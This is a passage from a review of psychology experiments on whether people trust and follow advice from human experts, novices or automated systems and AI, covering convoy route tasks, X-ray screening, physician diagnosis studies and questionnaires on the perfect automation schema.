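Lyons and Stokes (2011) published the first results in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*. Their 40 participants chose routes in scenarios of low, moderate and high risk, using explicit guidance from a human and information from an automated map. At higher risk, participants followed the human less often. Yet they reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on the human and on the automation, so here too, stated intentions did not match behavior.

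Lyons and Stokes took the result to suggest that people turn to automation when more is at stake. That would fit a bias toward automation, since people have most reason to pick the adviser they think more accurate when a mistake would be serious. The simplest alternative explanation is that the map changed. The 2009 plan was to raise the risk by changing the number of past bombs and the positions of enemy forces, and both appear on the map. If the later experiment raised it in the same way, participants in the high-risk condition also saw more evidence.

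An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a participant knows that one of two routes is three times as dangerous as the other, but not which. In the quiet scenario, the map shows one past attack on the first route and three on the second, which makes the odds 9 to 1 that the first is safer. In the dangerous scenario, it shows two and six, which makes the odds 81 to 1. In both scenarios, the human recommends the second route, and the participant believes the human is right 95% of the time. Alone, that advice makes the odds 19 to 1 that the second route is safer. The participant therefore follows the human in the quiet scenario and the map in the dangerous one, while trusting the human equally in both and giving no weight to the stakes.

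Calling the map "automation" is also questionable, because someone who counts the bombs, compares the routes and ignores the human has done the work personally. In the framework of Dzindolet and colleagues, high stakes should make people put in more effort and depend less on automated aids. In the convoy task, the extra effort would go into studying the map, and the experimenters would record this as more dependence on the automation. The human simply told participants what to do, so the two advisers differed in the form of their advice as well as its source.

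Pearson and colleagues also thought that 40 participants were too few, and they questioned whether the human's recommendations were consistent across scenarios. Every participant saw all the scenarios, so if the human's advice looked less sensible in the high-risk one, that alone could have moved people toward the map. Together with the changing map, these problems make the experiment weak evidence about how risk affects trust in machines.

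### One experiment in two papers

Pearson's group at North Carolina State University ran a larger version in which each participant made a single decision. It produced two papers, *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* and *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016). Both report 126 undergraduates (66 male, 60 female) with an average age of 19.2, and their figures for the internal consistency of the questionnaires are identical. They almost certainly describe the same people, so their agreement doesn't count as a replication.

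The students saw the map first, the officer first, or both at once. They chose a route, then answered questions about trust, workload and risk. About twenty questions on the officer, such as whether the students felt confident about his skills, came from a scale that management researchers use. Eleven questions on the map, such as whether they were wary of it, came from a scale for automated systems. A single question measured how risky the situation seemed, and a standard NASA questionnaire measured workload.

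*Differences in Trust* predicts trust in the officer from perceived risk and general trust in people, and trust in the map from workload and general trust. *In Automation We Trust?* uses all three predictors for both the officer and the map. Each coefficient below is the change in trust, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor.

| Relationship | Two predictors | Three predictors |
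|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk and trust in the officer | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| General trust and trust in the officer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Workload and trust in the map | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| General trust and trust in the map | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Students who thought the situation riskier trusted the officer more, and students who found the task more demanding trusted the map less. Both relationships were statistically significant but modest. Students' general tendency to trust mattered more, for both the map and the officer.

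The papers present the result on risk as the opposite of what Lyons and Stokes found. I would not go that far, because Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and recorded choices, while Pearson's group showed everyone the same situation and asked how risky it seemed.

Students whom the officer convinced may have seen the city as more dangerous because of what he told them, in which case trust raised perceived risk rather than the reverse.

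The result on workload has the same problem. Pearson and colleagues suggest that judging whether a tool deserves trust takes effort that busy people can't spare. But a student who found the map confusing would probably have reported both a harder task and less trust in the map. The workload questionnaire also had low internal consistency here (.49, compared with .87 or more for the trust scales), perhaps because it asked about physical effort in a task that people did with a mouse.

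*In Automation We Trust?* also divides trust in the officer into his perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Students who saw more risk rated all three higher, by about the same amount (coefficients of 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17, respectively). If they had only been judging his competence, their ratings of his ability should have risen more than the other two, so the pattern looks more like a generally warmer impression of him.

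The officer seems to have scored higher on trust than the map, but the questions about each differed so much that the wording could easily explain the gap. The two papers report the same averages but assign them to different measures, and only one way of matching them fits the regression coefficients. It gives total scores of 67.4 for the officer and 31.1 for the map. Per question, that is 3.2 to 3.5 out of 5 for the officer, depending on how many questions the researchers kept, and 2.8 for the map.

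More students took the officer's route than the map's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each of the 126 students made one choice. If nobody took the third route, the split would have to be about 75 to 51 to be significant, and a real preference of 55% to 45% would usually not produce a split that large.

Perceived risk and workload were related to trust but not to the choice of route. Pearson and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may be more distinct than they had expected. They did not report whether students who trusted the officer more than the map also took his route, which would be a more direct test.

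### Soldiers who took neither route

A poster, *Leading the Convoy*, compares 126 undergraduates with 29 members of US special operations forces, whose average age was 38. A significantly larger share of the military group took the route that neither adviser had recommended (p = .011). The undergraduates followed the map and the officer somewhat more often, but neither difference was significant. The military group also thought the situation was less risky and the task less demanding.

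The poster treats choosing the third route as a sign that people relied on their own reasoning. For someone with no knowledge of the subject, that choice makes sense only if both advisers do worse than chance. An experienced soldier may well have reasons the experimenters did not plan for, such as avoiding the route an enemy would expect. The comparison can't show that training made the difference, because there were only 29 soldiers and they were twice as old as the students. But it is a reason to be cautious about the other convoy results, since nearly all of them come from people who had no independent way to judge the advice.

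### Varying both pedigrees

None of these experiments controlled how competent the advisers seemed. An intelligence officer sounds like an expert, while a map doesn't suggest any particular level of expertise. *Who's the real expert here?* (Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn, 2019) varied the pedigree of both the human and the automated adviser in a similar convoy task, using descriptions modelled on Madhavan and Wiegmann's. People trusted the human more, and this reversed only when the machine had a far greater pedigree.

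Suppose that people judge an adviser by adding points for pedigree to a bonus for being human. When the pedigrees are equal, people prefer the human, so the bonus is above zero. When the machine's pedigree is far greater, they prefer the machine, so the bonus is smaller than the gap in pedigree. A good enough reputation can therefore outweigh the preference for a human adviser.

In the convoy task, the human had the lead when both advisers had the same pedigree, which is hard to reconcile with a general bias toward automation. In Madhavan's first study, machines kept their lead in perceived reliability whether the advisers were experts or novices. The competence account can explain the difference only by assuming that "expert" means more for a person than for a machine when the subject is enemy activity. That may be true, because a human expert on a city might hear things from residents that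 no database contains, but the descriptions were supposed to hold expertise constant.

Trust ratings strongly predicted whose advice people followed in the 2019 study, but in the 2016 study the factors associated with trust had no detectable relationship with choice. These results are compatible because giving one adviser a much better reputation creates large differences in trust, which are more likely to show up in behaviour than the ordinary variation among students who all read the same text.

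### Two advisers on one X-ray

Merritt and colleagues kept the detection task in their X-ray study but added a second adviser. People underused both the machine and the supposed human. *Leaving money on the table* showed that people also underuse single aids, but with two advisers some of the underuse may have been sensible.

When there are only two possible answers and the advisers disagree, the screener's answer will always match one adviser's. If the advisers are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, their verdicts cancel out, and the screener should answer from the image alone. Following either adviser would not help, though to an observer the screener would seem to be ignoring advice.

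If two independent advisers are each right 80% of the time and both report a knife, and half the bags hold one, the odds are 16 to 1 that the knife is there. A screener who overrules them on a vague impression is ignoring strong evidence. Advisers of unequal accuracy are still useful when they disagree. If a machine that is right 93% of the time reports a knife, and a person who is right 77% of the time reports none, the odds are still about 4 to 1 in favour of a knife, the same as for a single adviser who is right 80% of the time and reports one. To measure underuse with two advisers, researchers therefore need to separate the trials on which the advisers agree from those on which they disagree.

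Merritt and colleagues also looked at what made people favour one adviser. Among participants who took advice, those who liked the automation better than the human depended on it relatively more during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to whose advice they took. Participants may have relied at first on a general feeling about the two advisers and later on what they saw during the task. If so, liking should matter most in experiments like the 2016 convoy study, where people make one decision and never learn how it turned out.

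General attitudes also mattered in a study of investment advice. Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025), in *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, showed 804 people contradictory recommendations from an algorithm and a human expert. People with a favourable attitude toward algorithms were more inclined to follow the algorithm, and likewise for experts. The average preference for humans or machines in a study may therefore depend a good deal on who takes part.

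People who were more willing to take risks reported a stronger intention to follow the recommendation, whichever source it came from. Stated intentions show how attractive each recommendation seems. Because the recommendations contradicted each other, nobody could have followed both, and only a forced choice shows which one people follow. Lyons and Stokes found a shift in choices but no difference in intentions, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

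### Two advisers or a different task

The convoy studies differ from the soldier and luggage studies in at least two ways: people compare the advisers side by side, and the task is new. Either difference could explain why the human comes out ahead.

Side-by-side comparison can exaggerate a preference, as the example with 80% and 81% shows, but exaggeration alone can't reverse it. If people thought the machine slightly more accurate, a forced choice should produce a large majority for the machine. To turn a preference for machines into a preference for humans, the comparison would have to introduce something besides accuracy. Taking the map's route means turning down an officer who has just spent half a minute explaining his advice, which may make some people uncomfortable in a way that turning down a map would not.

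The change of task seems the more likely explanation. People readily associate searching a picture for a shape with machines, and the human in the soldier experiments was a student who had seen the same slides. The human adviser in the convoy task has his own information about how other people, the insurgents, are likely to act. The X-ray study, which used a detection task with two advisers, weakly supports this explanation. Its main finding was that people neglected both advisers, not that they favoured the human.

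The students in the 2016 study made one decision and saw no outcome, so visible mistakes can't explain the human's limited advantage in trust scores, and the schema's claim about errors doesn't apply. Their answers are evidence of what people think of a machine before they see how it performs, and nothing in them suggests that people thought it nearly perfect.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying both the task and the number of advisers. Participants would plan routes or screen luggage with a human adviser, a machine adviser or both, and the pedigrees would stay the same throughout. If the task matters, people planning routes with only a human adviser should follow the recommendation more often than people with only a machine. If the comparison matters, that difference should appear only when both advisers are present, and in luggage screening as well.

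## AI, expert and novice labels in experiments since 2022

People in the convoy task may have favoured the human adviser because they saw two advisers side by side, or because planning a route is so unlike searching a picture. In 2022, Rieger and colleagues found a similar preference when each participant had only one adviser and two of the three tasks involved judging images. Their human adviser was an expert, though, and none of the soldier experiments had included one.

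### Loans, X-rays and chemical containers

The group, based in Berlin, ran three online experiments with 300 participants each. Everyone worked through ten cases. In the first experiment, they decided how much to lend to invented loan applicants. In the second, they estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was bright enough to be possibly malignant. In the third, they used the share of orange pixels in an image to estimate how much of a chemical container's contents was reactive.

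Participants saw a recommendation before each answer. A third read that it came from an AI, described as an innovative technology based on deep neural networks. Another third read that it came from a well-established decision support system with a fixed algorithm, and the rest read that it came from a colleague with considerable experience of such cases. All read that their adviser was more than 90% reliable. Half the participants got ten correct recommendations. For the other half, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong (for example, a full loan for someone with large debts and no job).

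After the tenth case, participants rated how much they trusted their adviser, from 0 to 100.

| Task | Human expert | AI | Decision support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.73 | 76.35 | 78.31 |
| X-rays | 82.60 | 65.74 | 69.57 |
| Chemical containers | 78.75 | 66.75 | 67.13 |

In every task, participants trusted the human significantly more than either system, and their trust in the two systems hardly differed. The group repeated part of the X-ray experiment with a longer, widely used trust questionnaire and got the same result.

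They called this pattern an imperfect automation schema. *Imperfect Automation Schema*, a short glossary entry by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, defines it as trust in AI that is continuously lower than trust in human experts. Trust in both responds to failure in the same way, falling and then slowly recovering.

The 2022 experiments don't show that people expect machines to make more mistakes than humans. Participants in the loan task thought the three advisers were about equally reliable, and the paper reports no difference in perceived reliability between the labels in the other tasks. But when participants in the X-ray task were asked whether their adviser took responsibility for its actions, they gave the human an average of 5.07 out of 7, the AI 2.68 and the decision support system 2.99. People may trust a colleague who has to answer for mistakes more than a program, even if they expect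 the same number of mistakes from both.

Participants did not forecast the adviser's errors before the first case, and all of them had just read that it was more than 90% reliable. The experiments therefore don't show what participants would have expected from an AI if they had not been told its reliability.

Participants in the X-ray task estimated on average that their adviser was 77% reliable, when the true figure was 90% or 100%. The average estimates were 85% for loans and 75% for the containers. Rieger and colleagues worried that such underestimates could lead to disuse. But participants had no feedback on the ten cases, so they had to judge the recommendations by eye. Someone who thought 35% of an image was bright might well have counted an adviser's estimate of 25% as an error. The low reliability estimates may therefore partly reflect how often people disagreed with their adviser.

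The group measured behaviour by how far participants' answers departed from the recommendations. The label had no detectable effect on this in the loan task, and the paper reports none in the other two. The criterion model predicts this, because people who think a human and an AI are equally reliable should give their advice equal weight, however they feel about them otherwise. In the X-ray task, participants rated the human 17 points higher than the AI on trust but apparently did not follow the human more closely.

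When participants imagined being assessed themselves, their preference reversed, and they were more willing to be judged by at least one of the systems than by a human.

### What a single mistake can show

The wrong recommendation lowered perceived reliability in all three experiments, and in the two image tasks it also clearly lowered trust. Its effect was about the same for all three advisers. According to the perfect automation schema, the effect should have been larger for the AI and the decision support system.

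This is evidence against a large and lasting difference, but the experiments could easily have missed a brief one, because participants rated their adviser only after three more correct recommendations. In the earlier example, a person thinks that a machine is either sound or faulty, and that this one is probably sound. After six correct recommendations, this person would estimate the machine's accuracy at about 99%. One mistake would lower the estimate to 92%, and three more correct recommendations would raise it to 97%. The estimate for the human would go from 88% to 82% and then to 85%. So even someone with an all-or-none view of machines would have regained most of their lost confidence in the machine before rating it.

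Participants who saw the wrong recommendation departed further from their adviser's recommendations, but the measure covers all ten cases, including the one where they had good reason to depart. That case accounts for some of the difference, so the result doesn't show that people relied less on the adviser afterwards.

The researchers also excluded everyone who copied the obviously wrong recommendation exactly, because they couldn't tell whether these people were inattentive or trusted the adviser too much. This removed 77 people, about one in six of those who saw a mistake. If more of them had been advised by the AI than by the human, the exclusions would have hidden the kind of misuse that the perfect automation schema predicts.

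*Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, 2023) reports an experiment on hiring. Some participants saw a preselection of mostly male candidates, which suggested unfair bias. Participants trusted fully automated decisions less than human ones, but their reaction to the suspicious preselection didn't depend on who or what had made it.

### Adding a human novice

*The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports the Berlin group's next experiment. Participants did a simulated medical X-ray task with advice from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. For every participant, the advice was perfect in the first phase, imperfect in the second and perfect again in the third, so the researchers could follow trust as it fell and recovered.

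Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. They ranked the advisers' reliability in the same order, so this time the expert's advantage extended to expected accuracy. Trust, perceived reliability and dependence on the advice all fell when the advisers made errors and rose again afterwards. Participants forgave the three advisers about equally.

The ranking explains how two apparently contradictory findings can both be right. The Cameron students expected far fewer errors from a machine than from a human, but that human was an untrained peer, who ranks with the novice. The 2022 participants compared a machine with an experienced colleague. If people place machines between novices and experts, the same opinion of machines will look like trust in automation in the first experiment and scepticism in the second.

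It doesn't explain why participants in Madhavan's first luggage study thought the machine was more reliable even when the human was an expert. People may expect more of an "expert" in medicine than at an airport checkpoint, since doctors train for much longer than baggage screeners. The X-ray experiment also had no expert and novice versions of its AI, so we can't tell whether the AI came second because it was a machine or because participants thought it was less qualified than the expert.

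The finding on forgiveness is also less decisive than it sounds, because ordinary learning would produce very similar losses of trust under all three labels. In an invented example, people expect the expert to be right 90% of the time, the AI 85% and the novice 75%, and they hold each belief as firmly as if it came from 20 trials. They see 20 correct recommendations, then 20 more of which four are wrong. During the second set, their estimate falls by 5 points for the expert, 4 for the AI and 2.5 for the novice. Few experiments could detect such small differences. But if people counted each of the AI's mistakes twice, their estimate for the AI would fall by nearly 10 points, which would be much easier to detect. The result therefore makes a strong bias against machines' mistakes unlikely, but a weak one is still possible.

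### Physicians and chest X-rays

Participants in these online experiments had no medical training, so they had to trust that the expert was better, whereas physicians have their own idea of how good a colleague or a program is likely to be. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine each diagnosed eight patients from real chest X-rays. They received a suggested diagnosis for every patient, and two of the eight suggestions were wrong.

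Human experts had prepared all the advice. Half the physicians read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a well-trained deep-learning model, and the other half read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. Both descriptions said the adviser performed on par with experts in the field, which matched the two advisers' stated expertise more closely than most label experiments do.

Radiologists still rated the advice about half a point lower on a seven-point scale when it carried the AI label. The other physicians showed no significant difference. If the radiologists believed the description of the AI as equal to them in skill, presumed competence can hardly explain their lower ratings. But they may not have believed it, since people who read X-rays for a living have reason to doubt that a program is as good as they are. The gap between the labels was about the same for right and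 wrong advice, so there was no sign that the radiologists judged the AI's mistakes more harshly.

The label had no significant effect on the accuracy of the final diagnoses either, but accuracy isn't the best measure of dependence. A label that made physicians more dependent on the advice would raise their accuracy on the six patients with right advice and lower it on the two with wrong advice, so much of the change could cancel out in the average. The better test is whether the label had a different effect on right and wrong advice. The difference was not significant for radiologists (p = .39) or for the other physicians (p = .11).

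Physicians often followed wrong advice from both sources. Among the radiologists, 28% were wrong about both patients for whom they received wrong advice, as were 42% of the other physicians. This shows that advice can strongly influence professionals who are free to ignore it, but two such patients per physician are too few to tell whether some doctors are consistently gullible.

The group repeated the experiment about two years later with 223 physicians in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023). The labels were the same, but all the advice was correct, and half the X-rays had arrows pointing to the area behind the diagnosis. The abstract reports higher ratings for AI advice, but the results don't support this. For both radiologists and other physicians, ratings differed by no more than 0.04 points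 between the labels, and neither difference was significant.

The AI label seemed to affect diagnoses this time. For advice without arrows, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about twice as high under the AI label. For a typical physician outside radiology, the estimated rise was from about 85% correct to about 92%. With arrows, the label made little difference. Because all the advice was correct, physicians could be accurate only by accepting it. The result therefore shows that they accepted more of the advice labelled as coming from AI, but it can't show that the label improved their judgement. The evidence is also somewhat fragile, because the effect wasn't significant in either group of physicians when the researchers analysed them separately.

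Gaube and colleagues compared the ratings from their two studies, using only correct advice without arrows.

| Label | Study with some wrong advice | Study with only correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.96 | 5.28 |
| Human radiologist | 5.28 | 5.26 |

Physicians who had also received wrong advice gave the AI lower ratings, even for its correct suggestions, but did not rate the human lower. The researchers saw this as support for earlier findings that people are less lenient with an AI than with a human when it errs. The perfect automation schema predicts this result, which is the best evidence for the schema in these newer experiments.

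But the studies were two years apart, and physicians may have come to view medical AI more favorably. The researchers found no difference between the samples in attitudes toward AI that would account for the change, though a short questionnaire could miss one. The first study's data could help settle this. Each physician saw the patients in a random order, so if mistakes caused the change, ratings of the AI's correct advice should drop after the first wrong diagnosis, while ratings of the human's correct advice should not.

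### When the human is another amateur

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, report seven experiments that mostly support the ranking from the Berlin experiments, which placed a machine above an ordinary person. In the main task, which was much like the search for a soldier, two patches of visual noise appeared on a screen, and one of them contained a faint striped pattern.

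In the experiment on advice, 52 people chose a patch, saw a choice attributed to either "another participant" or a computer algorithm, and could then change their minds. The experimenters generated both advisers' choices in the same way, so the advisers were equally accurate. When the adviser disagreed, participants switched to the adviser's choice 29.5% of the time overall. The odds of switching were about four times as high for the algorithm as for the other participant, and people also rated the algorithm more competent and more trustworthy.

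Participants probably did not overuse the algorithm, although this result looks like overuse. Suppose a person and an adviser are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently. Under the criterion model, the person should defer whenever their own evidence is weak, which is in about 57% of disagreements. On average, participants deferred much less often than that. The algorithm label seems to have reduced a general tendency to underuse advice, which was strongest when the adviser was human.

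In the other experiments, people watched the human and machine advisers work and guessed how confident each was. They judged the machine to be more confident in visual tasks and in a quiz about the populations of countries. When the task was naming the emotion on a face, they saw no overall difference between the two in confidence, competence or trustworthiness. People's faith in machines therefore depends on the task, as the competence account would suggest.

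The last experiment replaced the human with a second algorithm. Participants first saw one algorithm perform at 54% accuracy and the other at 79%. The experimenters then made both 65% accurate without telling participants. Participants still thought the formerly better algorithm was more confident, by 3.8 points out of 100, and trusted it more. Beliefs about accuracy can therefore affect how people see an adviser even when the label is the same.

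Beliefs about accuracy may not be the full explanation. In a comparable experiment with a person and an algorithm, the difference was 8.8 points. For beliefs about accuracy alone to explain this, people would have to assume a much bigger gap between human and machine than the 25 points that separated the two algorithms. The Cameron students' forecasts implied a gap of only 16 points. This comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in other ways, but the word "algorithm" itself may also have had some effect.

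A French experiment found an even stronger preference for machine advice. In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) had 48 people answer 20 questions about wilderness survival in a chat window. Half chatted with "Hugo", a human researcher, and half with a supposed chatbot called COCCO. An experimenter secretly sent the messages for both. On some questions, the assistant disputed the participant's answer, whether or not it was correct, and sometimes added a hint.

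Participants changed 64% of the answers the chatbot disputed and 31% of those Hugo disputed. The difference was largest when the assistant only expressed doubt, without giving a hint. Participants then changed half the answers for the chatbot and 13% for Hugo. Yet they rated the two assistants as equally helpful, with averages of 6.67 and 6.75 out of 10. In Berlin, by contrast, the label had changed the ratings but not behaviour.

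The two assistants differed in more than their label. COCCO replied in about two seconds and Hugo in about twelve. Hugo also had a smiling photograph, made small typing errors and varied his wording more. His profile identified him as a member of the research team, and a researcher who asks "are you sure?" may seem to be testing whether people will stick to their answers. Amiot and colleagues acknowledge that people with Hugo had more reason to think their own behaviour was being studied. Being a researcher also didn't make him an expert on survival. The difference in results is too big to dismiss, but it is hard to say how much of it comes from the word "chatbot".

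### Experts and AI in sport, money and health

*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tests the labels more cleanly. Just before the 2024 Olympics, 273 people, many of them active in the sports concerned, estimated each team's chances of winning in football, handball or field hockey. For most matches they also saw a percentage labelled as coming from "an expert" or "an AI". The researchers had made up these percentages, setting them either a little too high or a little too low, with about 15 points between the two versions.

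Seeing the higher number rather than the lower one raised participants' own estimates by 4.75 points on average, about a third of the gap between the two numbers. The shift was about 5.4 points for the AI and 4.1 for the expert, not a significant difference (p = .16). Participants were slightly more confident in their estimates when they had seen an AI's number. But when the researchers asked at the end which source had helped most, 29% chose the expert and 17% the AI. Just over half said that neither had helped, though their estimates had also moved toward the numbers.

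As in the loan task and the first study of physicians, people expressed a preference for the human expert but did not follow the expert more. This may be because questions about help or trust cover more than accuracy, as with the trust ratings in the luggage and radar experiments. The behavioural measures may also be too noisy to detect a small preference, although the sports study had nearly 5,000 estimates and its result leaned toward the AI.

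Experts and AIs also write differently, and the effect of this difference can be mistaken for an effect of the label. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) separates style from label in an experiment with 285 people. The researchers wrote the same financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and reasoning constant. Some participants saw the correct labels, some saw none, and some saw the wrong ones.

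Participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, and on eight of ten when there were no labels, so most of the planner's advantage came from the writing. But the label did matter for the AI-style advice, which participants thought was better, and better suited to the situation, when it was wrongly labeled as the planner's or the forum's. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes a similar design, in which AI-style advice carried the forum's label in one task and the planner's in another. An average over both tasks can show that the AI label lowers ratings, but not whether people would prefer an AI to an amateur.

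Health advice produced a clearer preference for the human. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), 1,502 American adults read advice to fictional patients on diet, chest pain and egg freezing. They found it more credible from a licensed human nurse than from an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. In the diet and chest pain scenarios, whether the advice agreed with common sense mattered about as much as its source, and sometimes more. Readers who were sceptical of medicine in general rated the human nurse as less competent, and the AI nurse as more competent, than other readers did.

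### Whether "AI" means what "contrast detector" meant

The contrast detector in the soldier experiments had a single function, and no student had used it before. "AI" can now mean an X-ray classifier or a general-purpose chatbot that sometimes invents facts. If people trust AI less than they trusted the contrast detector, the reason may be that they are judging a different kind of machine.

Several of these experiments varied the type of machine, and it made little difference. The decision support system in the 2022 experiments had a fixed algorithm and a long record of use, so it resembled older automation much more than a neural network does, but participants trusted it about as much as the AI. Colombatto and Fleming called their machine a robot in some experiments and a computer algorithm in others, and the machine came out ahead of the human under both names. In the health study, the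 "AI nurse" was trained specially on medical data, but its advice was still less credible than the human nurse's. Candrian and Scherer did find that wording mattered, since their participants reacted better to an error by "AI" than to one by an algorithm.

None of these experiments compares the two machines directly, because people in the 2020s may understand even "decision support system" differently from students in 1999. A better test would reuse the Fort Sill slides. Some participants would read the original description of the contrast detector, and others that an AI had searched the photographs. Other groups would have a previous participant or a trained army scout as their adviser. Everyone would predict the adviser's errors before seeing the first slide.

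The dates of the existing experiments rule out the simple explanation that chatbots taught people machines are fallible. Rieger and colleagues collected their data between November 2020 and April 2021, well before ChatGPT appeared, and their participants already trusted the human expert more than the machine. Colombatto and Fleming preregistered their visual experiments between December 2022 and September 2024, when chatbots were widely covered in the news, and their participants still thought the machine was better than another person like themselves.

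## Questionnaires that measure the schema in individuals

Experiments with labels compare the average answers of groups, so they can't show whether the people who expect the most of a machine are also the ones who lose trust in it after a mistake, as the perfect automation schema requires. Suppose half a group expects almost no errors and keeps trusting the machine after the few it sees, while the other half expects many errors and loses trust after each one. Nobody in this group holds the schema, but the group's average trust will still start fairly high and drop after a mistake.

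Researchers can instead measure people's beliefs with a questionnaire beforehand, and then check whether the answers predict trust and behaviour. But they cannot randomly assign beliefs, so high scorers may differ from low scorers in other ways that could explain the results.

### The items

Most later studies use a questionnaire that Merritt, Unnerstall, Lee and Huber (2015) introduced in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*. One part measures high expectations, with items such as "Automated systems rarely make mistakes". The other measures all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all, with items such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken". People usually answer on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

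Carretta, Cucinelli and colleagues print a seven-item version in *Expectations of bank automation*, a survey of 572 Italian adults. The other three items on high expectations in that version are that automated systems perform 100% perfectly, that people can always count on them for accurate decisions, and that nobody has any reason to question those decisions. The remaining all-or-none items are that a system is completely useless if it makes a mistake, and that only faulty systems give imperfect results.

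Three of the four items on high expectations therefore describe perfection. A Cameron student who expected 14 errors in 200 trials might agree that the contrast detector would rarely make mistakes (4 points) but strongly disagree with the other three items (1 point each). The student would score 1.75 out of 5, even though researchers cite forecasts like this one, of 93% accuracy, as evidence for the schema. Someone with a low score doesn't think machines are flawless but may still expect them to do very well.

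Average scores are fairly low. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, 475 online workers answered the questionnaire, and in Chung and Yang's (2024) *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, 130 people answered it before a surveillance task.

| Sample | High expectations (out of 5) | All-or-none thinking (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 475 online workers | 2.65 | 2.70 |
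| 130 people in the surveillance task | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| 572 Italian adults | 3.05 | 2.70 |

The midpoint is 3, so even the Italians, who came closest to agreeing with the items on high expectations, were neutral on average. These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* that people commonly assume machines are perfect until they learn otherwise. Yet the 475 online workers averaged 3.92 on a separate questionnaire about their general tendency to trust machines, so they were well disposed toward machines without thinking them perfect.

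### One schema or two beliefs

The questionnaire's two parts, high expectations and all-or-none thinking, had correlations of only .05 and .38 in the two samples from 2015, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the schema were a single belief, people who scored high on one part would usually score high on the other. Merritt and her colleagues concluded that the two might be better treated as separate constructs.

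The correlation was much higher among the 475 online workers, at .60. Like the 2015 correlations, it is an estimate of how closely the underlying beliefs are related, corrected for noise in people's answers. The correlation between the workers' actual scores was .38. Among the Italians it was .23, which a similar correction would raise to about .30. Even at a correlation of .60, the two beliefs share only about a third of their variation, and at .30 they share less than a tenth. Many people must therefore expect a great deal of machines without thinking that one error means a machine is broken.

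The questionnaire is also rather imprecise. Among the online workers, answers to items within the same part did not agree very well (internal consistencies of .69 and .64, where researchers usually want at least .70), and the two-part model fitted the data poorly. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues wrote an updated version with acceptable consistency, but it was only about as good as the old one at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use.

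That isn't very surprising, because raising a scale's internal consistency from .64 to .80 would increase its correlation with trust from .27 to only about .30.

### Which belief predicts the loss of trust

Participants in the two 2015 studies filled in the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. All-or-none thinking was associated with a loss of trust after the aid's errors, while high expectations were not. Merritt and her colleagues suggested that the all-or-none items alone might best represent the schema.

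The result fits the earlier calculation, in which a high expectation had little effect on how much one mistake lowered a person's estimate of a machine, but the belief that a machine is either sound or faulty had a large effect. It counts against the schema as Dzindolet and colleagues proposed it, in which people turn against a machine because they expected it to be near-perfect.

Oddly, though, high expectations did not predict any loss of trust, since ordinary learning alone should lower high estimates more than low ones. The items concern automated systems in general, so they may be a poor measure of what people expected of the particular aid they were using.

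A related questionnaire better predicts what people expect of a particular system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people estimated an AI's accuracy from 0 to 100 before seeing any results. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an estimate about 7 points higher, after controlling for AI literacy and how much people enjoy thinking. Two people who are two points apart on that scale would differ by about 15 points in their forecasts, nearly as much as the 16-point gap between the Cameron students' forecasts for the contrast detector and for the previous participant. People who knew more about AI also made higher forecasts.

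### Trust in robots and in a pilot's safety system

High expectations seem to matter more for how much people trust a machine than for how much trust they lose. Lyons and Guznov (2019) ran two simulator studies in which people interacted with a robot, then surveyed F-16 pilots about the automatic system that keeps their aircraft from hitting the ground. In all three studies, people with high expectations of automation reported more trust, while all-or-none thinking was unrelated to trust.

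The pilots are a valuable sample because most studies in this field use students and online workers. But the pilots already knew about the system when they answered, so some may have formed high expectations of automation because this system had worked well.

*Trust in the Danger Zone* (Lin, Panganiban and colleagues, 2022) cites those studies but found the opposite pattern. Its 118 students travelled through 24 simulated street scenes with a robot that judged whether each scene was threatening. Students with high all-or-none scores trusted the robot's judgements less (a correlation of −.27), and high expectations made no detectable difference. The correlation is modest, accounting for about 7% of the variation in trust, and all-or-none scores were almost unrelated (−.09) to trust as measured by a standard questionnaire at the end.

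Nobody told these students whether the robot had been right, so the result can't be a reaction to confirmed errors. They could see when its judgement didn't fit the scene, and they trusted it less when it didn't. But the robot called only one obviously dangerous scene safe and one quiet scene threatening. All-or-none thinkers may have reacted strongly to those two scenes, or they may have been warier of the robot from the start. Separate correlations for scenes where the robot seemed right and scenes where it seemed wrong would help to decide between these explanations.

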